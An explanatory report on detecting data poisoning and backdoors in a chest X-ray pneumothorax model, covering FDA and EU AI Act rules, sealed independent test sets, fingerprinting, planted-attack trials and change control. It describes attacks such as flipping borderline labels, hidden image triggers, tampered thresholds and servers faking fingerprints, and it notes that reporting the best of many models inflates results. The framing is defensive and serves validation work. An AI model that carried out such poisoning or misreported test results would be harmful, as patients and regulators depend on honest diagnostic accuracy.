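A hospital should protect patients before it is 97% sure of manipulation. Suppose that leaving a manipulated model in use for another month would do 100 times as much harm as pausing a sound one. Pausing is then better whenever the probability of manipulation is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, so the first alarm is enough. In this case, the hospital could stop using the model's results for children and have radiologists re-read recent children's films that the model classified as healthy. The vendor should warn other hospitals that use the same version. These steps also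 make sense if the cause turns out to be a faulty program, and the hospital can reverse them.

Accusing someone is much harder to undo. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty person, the probability that this particular person did it has to be above 20 in 21, or about 95%, to justify an accusation. If five people shared an account, a 97% chance that somebody changed the labels is weak evidence against any one of them.

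The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch paediatric nurse, shows how badly this can go wrong. In 2003, and again on appeal in 2004, courts convicted de Berk of murdering patients. At the original trial, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths occurring on de Berk's shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later objected that the data were biased and the model unrealistic, and showed that the chance might have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010 after a retrial.

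The criminologist had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where de Berk had worked. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. With enough hospitals, multiplying p-values makes almost any nurse look guilty. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would get a product of about 1 in a million. An auditor who multiplies p-values from 20 sites or patient groups would make the same mistake.

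De Berk was also a highly rated nurse who had quickly earned harder assignments, and deaths on the ward rose at about that time. The hospital had also begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to the ward. Similarly, the annotator whose labels new readers contradict most often may be the one assigned the hardest films. Investigators should check how the hospital assigned the films before comparing annotators.

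De Berk could not explain the deaths when the judges asked. Independent experts later identified many possible causes that the first investigation had missed or ignored. An annotator is even less likely to know about a scanner fault or a change in the labelling software, so an annotator's failure to explain the pattern isn't evidence of guilt. Before naming anyone, the auditor needs evidence that ties the changes to that person, such as login records, and an independent review of the innocent explanations.

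## Show a regulator that validation could have revealed manipulation

An investigation like the one into the 300 flagged films depends on evidence collected earlier, such as each radiologist's separate readings and a fingerprint of the model that passed its tests. The vendor can collect most of it before selling the model, because regulators already ask for evidence of accuracy and security. But a model can score well on accuracy even if someone has tampered with it. The vendor also needs to work out how large a manipulation the tests could have missed, which the main American and European rules don't clearly require.

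### What US law and guidance ask for

Vendors must comply with the law. Final guidance gives the FDA's current advice, but vendors can take another approach that satisfies the law. Draft guidance is a proposal open to comment, and the FDA uses discussion papers only to gather views.

The law is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the section has applied since March 2023 to new applications for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The pneumothorax model would almost certainly qualify, so its vendor would have to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components. Section 524B does not mention training labels.

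*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, final guidance issued in February 2026, recommends a threat model that covers suppliers, manufacturing and updates. For the pneumothorax model, the suppliers would include the website that provided the base model and the hospitals that contribute films. The guidance also suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter its traffic. A vendor can prepare this part of the file using CR515, a voluntary report on threat modelling published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body.

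The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with AI more directly and lists seven threats. Three are data poisoning, model evasion (the FDA's term for altering inputs to deceive a model) and model bias, which includes backdoors. The others are performance drift, deliberate overfitting, data leakage and the theft of models or their secrets. The suggested defences against poisoning include authenticating the data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier.

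In the same draft, the FDA recommends that vendors explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how they handled equivocal or missing results. If clinicians supplied the diagnoses, the vendor should report their number and qualifications, what they could see, how it combined their answers, and how much those answers varied. The FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions.

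The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA moved it from a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 to the top priorities for fiscal 2027. An auditor can use the draft's advice but shouldn't describe it as a requirement.

A separate final guidance covers changes that the FDA approves in advance under a predetermined change control plan. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA finalised it in December 2024 with a new section on version control. The current version dates from August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

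In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that the paper sets no expectations for vendors. The paper doesn't cover an ordinary pneumothorax classifier, but it raises a problem the vendor shares. Companies often build on another company's model and can't see how it was made. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA asks about master files for these base models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential details without showing them to its customers.

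### What European law will ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks than section 524B. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security must include measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

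These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. The new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education have an earlier date, 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. The 2028 date applies even to a diagnostic program sold as separate software, because EU medical device law covers it.

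The AI Act will apply alongside the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires clinical evidence and protection against unauthorised access. Taylor Wessing reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices into a part of the Act where its high-risk requirements would not have applied directly. But they did narrow the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament. The narrower definition probably won't exempt the pneumothorax model, because the Act also covers AI that is itself a regulated product and needs an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does.

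Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new law clarifies the scope of the grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. Under the original Act, such a system became subject to the duties only after a significant change in its design. The vendor of an older model will therefore need to decide, with legal advice, whether yearly retraining counts as a significant change.

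### Compare the security file with the accuracy file

The table compares the texts on the two subjects that an auditor needs to connect.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Manipulation | Uncertain diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | US law | Requires cybersecurity in general | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Final US guidance | Recommends a threat model and security testing | Not part of its advice on threat models |
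| AI device guidance | US draft | Names poisoning, altered inputs and backdoors | Asks about uncertainty and variation between readers |
| Article 15 | EU law, applying to medical devices from August 2028 | Names poisoning and altered inputs | Not mentioned |

The US draft puts details of attacks and defences in the "Cybersecurity/Interoperability" part of an application and the reference standard for the clinical test in the "Performance Testing" part. The minimum security tests it lists are fuzz testing, which feeds malformed input to the software, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Neither would detect a false diagnosis entered by an authorised annotator.

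Suppose honest readers miss 20% of confirmed pneumothoraces, and some annotators deliberately relabel a tenth of the rest as "healthy". The security team fingerprints the labels when they arrive, and the fingerprints match at every later check. The clinical team finds that 28% of the confirmed cases have the wrong label, and reports this as ordinary disagreement because other studies have found similar rates. Both teams have followed the advice, but neither has checked whether the extra 8 percentage points came from honest readers.

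The FDA does connect security and accuracy risks in other ways. In its final cybersecurity guidance, it calls safety and security risk management "distinct but connected processes" and recommends that vendors explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. In the draft, it suggests monitoring a model's performance as a defence against forged data. Some of its clinical advice, such as keeping test data away from developers, also protects against tampering, though the stated purpose is to stop developers adjusting the model to the test.

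But these connections mostly run from a known security weakness to the harm it could cause patients. An auditor also needs to start from the disagreement between readers and work out what manipulation it could hide. Neither the draft's advice on reference standards nor its list of security controls requires this calculation, and neither does Article 15, which covers accuracy and cybersecurity together.

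The FDA has good reasons for separate security and safety assessments. It explains in its cybersecurity guidance that past data can't show how likely an attack is, so security specialists assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, whereas safety specialists usually estimate probabilities. The amount of documentation also depends on the security risk, which may be small even when a software fault would be serious. The FDA also leaves technical choices to vendors, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* notes that the guidance requires no specific technical measures.

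A vendor can still calculate the smallest manipulation its study could detect. The calculation requires an assumed attack size, the error rate without manipulation and the number of test cases, but not the probability of an attack. Separate teams can do the work as long as someone compares their results.

### Have someone else hold the test set

An attacker who can change both training and test labels can hide the damage. The FDA's draft asks vendors to describe how they keep test data apart from development data, and says the two sets should generally come from different sites. A vendor can go further by giving a sealed test set to an independent custodian, such as a university hospital with no financial interest in the model.

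1. The custodian collects films from hospitals that supplied no training data, along with later tests that confirm the diagnosis.
2. Several radiologists read every film separately, and the custodian keeps each answer.
3. The custodian fingerprints the images, labels and readings, and deposits the fingerprints with a third party, which records the date.
4. The vendor files its analysis plan, including the patient groups it will report, and then delivers the finished model.
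5. One employee runs the model without access to the labels and fingerprints the list of scores. Another then matches the scores with the labels.
6. The custodian reports the results of every run, including failed ones, but doesn't return results for individual films.

If someone later changes a label to improve the result, the dataset will no longer match its deposited fingerprint. Splitting the work in step 5 prevents the person running the model from adjusting scores to fit the diagnoses. Two employees could still collude, and the seal can't correct a label that was false when the custodian recorded it.

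Step 6 matters because repeated tests can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a vendor submits 20 models, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and reports only the best result on 450 pneumothoraces. If the models' errors were unrelated, chance alone would raise that result about 2.6 percentage points above 90% on average. The gain would be smaller for similar models, which tend to miss the same films.

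The vendor must also account for films that the software rejects. The FDA warns in its draft that a quality filter may discard difficult cases as "low quality", and recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every discarded case as an error. If a filter rejects 10 of 100 pneumothoraces and the model detects 84 of the other 90, its sensitivity is 93% on the films it reads but 84% in the worst case. An attacker could also tamper with the filter so that films from one group of patients never get a result.

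### Tie the tested model to the deployed one

A hospital learns little from a good test result if it runs a different model from the one tested. In its draft, the FDA asks vendors to describe any differences between the tested and released versions and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. Matching fingerprints can confirm that the two versions are the same.

Someone could change the system's diagnoses without touching the file of learned numbers, by altering the threshold, the quality filter or the code that adjusts a film's brightness. The vendor should therefore list the fingerprint of every component that affects the diagnosis, including the software libraries, and then fingerprint and sign the list. The custodian puts the list's fingerprint in the test report, and the hospital checks it at installation and after every update.

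Some differences are legitimate. A hospital may choose its own threshold. The report should then give results for each permitted setting, and the log should record the one in use. A vendor may also convert a model to run faster on a particular computer, which changes the fingerprint. The custodian can then run both versions on the sealed films and report the largest change in score and the number of diagnoses that changed. If tiny score changes move 12 borderline films across the threshold, the hospital should know about them.

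An attacker who controls the hospital's server could make it report the expected fingerprint while running another model. Staff should therefore sometimes copy the files to a separate computer and fingerprint them there. Even then, a match can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the tested model.

### Plant attacks and report how many the tests found

A vendor can get more direct evidence by attacking copies of its own model. One team trains several copies on poisoned data and several on untouched data. A second team, which doesn't know which copies are which, runs the label checks while the custodian runs the sealed test. The vendor then reports how many poisoned copies the checks and the test caught, and how many clean copies they wrongly flagged.

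The attacks should come from the threat model and include some that the vendor expects to miss, such as label flips on borderline films. If the tests detect ten attacks out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because a method with that rate would detect all ten about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the vendor would need to detect all 59 of 59 attacks.

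These results apply only to the kinds of attack that the vendor planted. The poisoned copies are dangerous, so the vendor should keep them on an isolated computer and set its release system to reject any model whose fingerprint matches one of theirs.

### An example for the chest X-ray model

All entries in this one-page summary are invented. The smallest detectable changes are calculated at a 5% significance level and 80% power, as in the earlier sample-size calculation.

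| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Pneumothorax model, version 4.0; orders the radiologists' reading queue and supports insurance claims |
| Main threats | Altered images; poisoned labels from a contributing hospital; a backdoor in the base model; a changed threshold |
| Sealed test set | 1,700 films from four hospitals outside the training data; a same-day CT scan showed a pneumothorax in 450 and none in 1,050; no later test settled the other 200 |
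| Readings | Three radiologists per film, reading separately; they disagreed on 120 of the 450 confirmed pneumothoraces |
| Sensitivity | 90% on the confirmed cases (405 of 450); 72% to 92% if the 200 unsettled films count |
| Groups chosen in advance | Children; each sex; each scanner manufacturer; films on which readers disagreed |
| Smallest fall in sensitivity the test would probably detect | Overall, from 90% to 86%; children (100 cases), from 90% to 80%; disputed films (120 cases), from 80% to 69% |
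| Smallest label poisoning the study would probably detect | 10% of correct positive labels flipped, if honest readers miss 20%; based on 450 confirmed cases from the training hospitals and 450 from the sealed set |
| Planted attacks found | Half of children's positive labels flipped: 10 of 10 copies; a tenth of positive labels flipped, all on borderline films: 2 of 10; a trigger in the corner of the image: 0 of 10 |
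| False alarms | 1 of 10 clean copies |
| Fingerprints | Model and settings, training images and labels, sealed test set, with dates of deposit |
| Not covered | Backdoors with an unknown trigger; images altered before the scanner signs them |
| Repeat the tests after | Retraining, conversion, a new threshold or a new use of the results |

The range for sensitivity comes from the 200 unsettled films, of which the model called 90 positive and 110 negative. If all 110 negatives had a pneumothorax and none of the 90 positives did, the model caught 405 of 560, or 72%. In the opposite case, it caught 495 of 540, or 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but a file that gave only the 90% sensitivity on settled films would leave out the films where an attacker could most easily hide manipulation.

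The entry for children also shows that the test would probably not detect an attack that made the model miss a pneumothorax in five more of every 100 children who have one. The FDA's draft requires enough patients for a firm conclusion about a group only if the vendor makes a specific claim about that group. That is reasonable for an ordinary accuracy study, but the vendor should test more patients from any group that the threat model identifies as a likely target.

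The label comparison also works only if the patients and radiologists at the training hospitals resemble those in the sealed set.

A regulator might reasonably hesitate over a file showing that eight of ten attacks on borderline films and every test with a trigger went undetected, but omitting these results would not make the model less vulnerable. The regulator can respond by limiting the model's use, for example by allowing it to order the reading queue but not to support insurance claims until the vendor has better evidence about its base model.

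### Control what happens after approval

Each retraining introduces films and labels that the original tests did not cover. US law lets a vendor change a model without a new application if the changes follow a change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. The plan describes the intended changes, how the vendor will make and test them, and their risks. The pneumothorax vendor could therefore send hospitals a retrained model each year without the FDA reviewing that year's films.

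The plan should require the vendor to repeat the label checks on new data and the sealed test on the new model before release. It should specify who can stop an update, how hospitals will return to the previous version, and how far performance may fall. The vendor has to set these limits before seeing the results, or it could explain away a suspicious drop.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow attack. If the plan allows sensitivity to fall by 2 percentage points per update, five updates could reduce it from 90% to 80% without breaking the limit. The plan should also limit the total loss since the version the FDA first reviewed, overall and for each group.

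Repeated use weakens the sealed set, because the vendor learns a little from every result. The custodian could replace a quarter of the films each year and give the retired ones to the vendor, which could then study its mistakes. The custodian could still compare this year's model directly with last year's on the remaining films. Vendors should never train on films that are still in the sealed set.

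Monitoring in hospitals can add evidence, but the FDA says in its draft that it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k), the common route for devices similar to one already on sale. For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). That might work for ordinary faults that become visible in use, but it is riskier for manipulation, which monitoring can easily miss without reliable labels.

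### What this would cost a small developer

Radiologists' time is one of the easier costs to estimate. Reading 1,700 films three times each makes 5,100 readings. If each reading takes two minutes and radiologists are paid $250 an hour, both assumed for illustration, the readings would take 170 hours and cost $42,500. Finding films with a same-day CT scan, paying the custodian and training the attacked copies would cost extra.

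Most of these costs don't depend on how many hospitals buy the model. If the whole file cost $200,000, a vendor with 500 customers would spend $400 per hospital, while one with ten would spend $20,000. Strict demands could therefore favour large companies or discourage hospitals from following the Mayo Clinic in building their own models. With fewer vendors, one poisoned model could also affect more patients.

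Several vendors could share the cost of a sealed set for the same disease. But more vendors would then learn from its results, and a corrupt custodian could affect every product tested on it. Two custodians with separate sets would reduce that risk but cost more.

Other precautions cost little because they mostly require organisation. Even for a model that only orders the reading queue, the vendor should keep individual readings, fingerprint files and choose patient groups in advance. A small vendor could start with 100 confirmed pneumothoraces and state that the test would probably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% only if it reached about 80%. The regulator could then ask for a larger study if the vendor wanted the model to support payments or to report normal films without a radiologist.

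The FDA may be reluctant to add requirements. In January 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports. The commissioner at the time, Makary, also planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's guidance on software and digital health, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). But hospitals can make the validation file a condition of purchase without waiting for a new rule, and they can require a new file with every retrained version.
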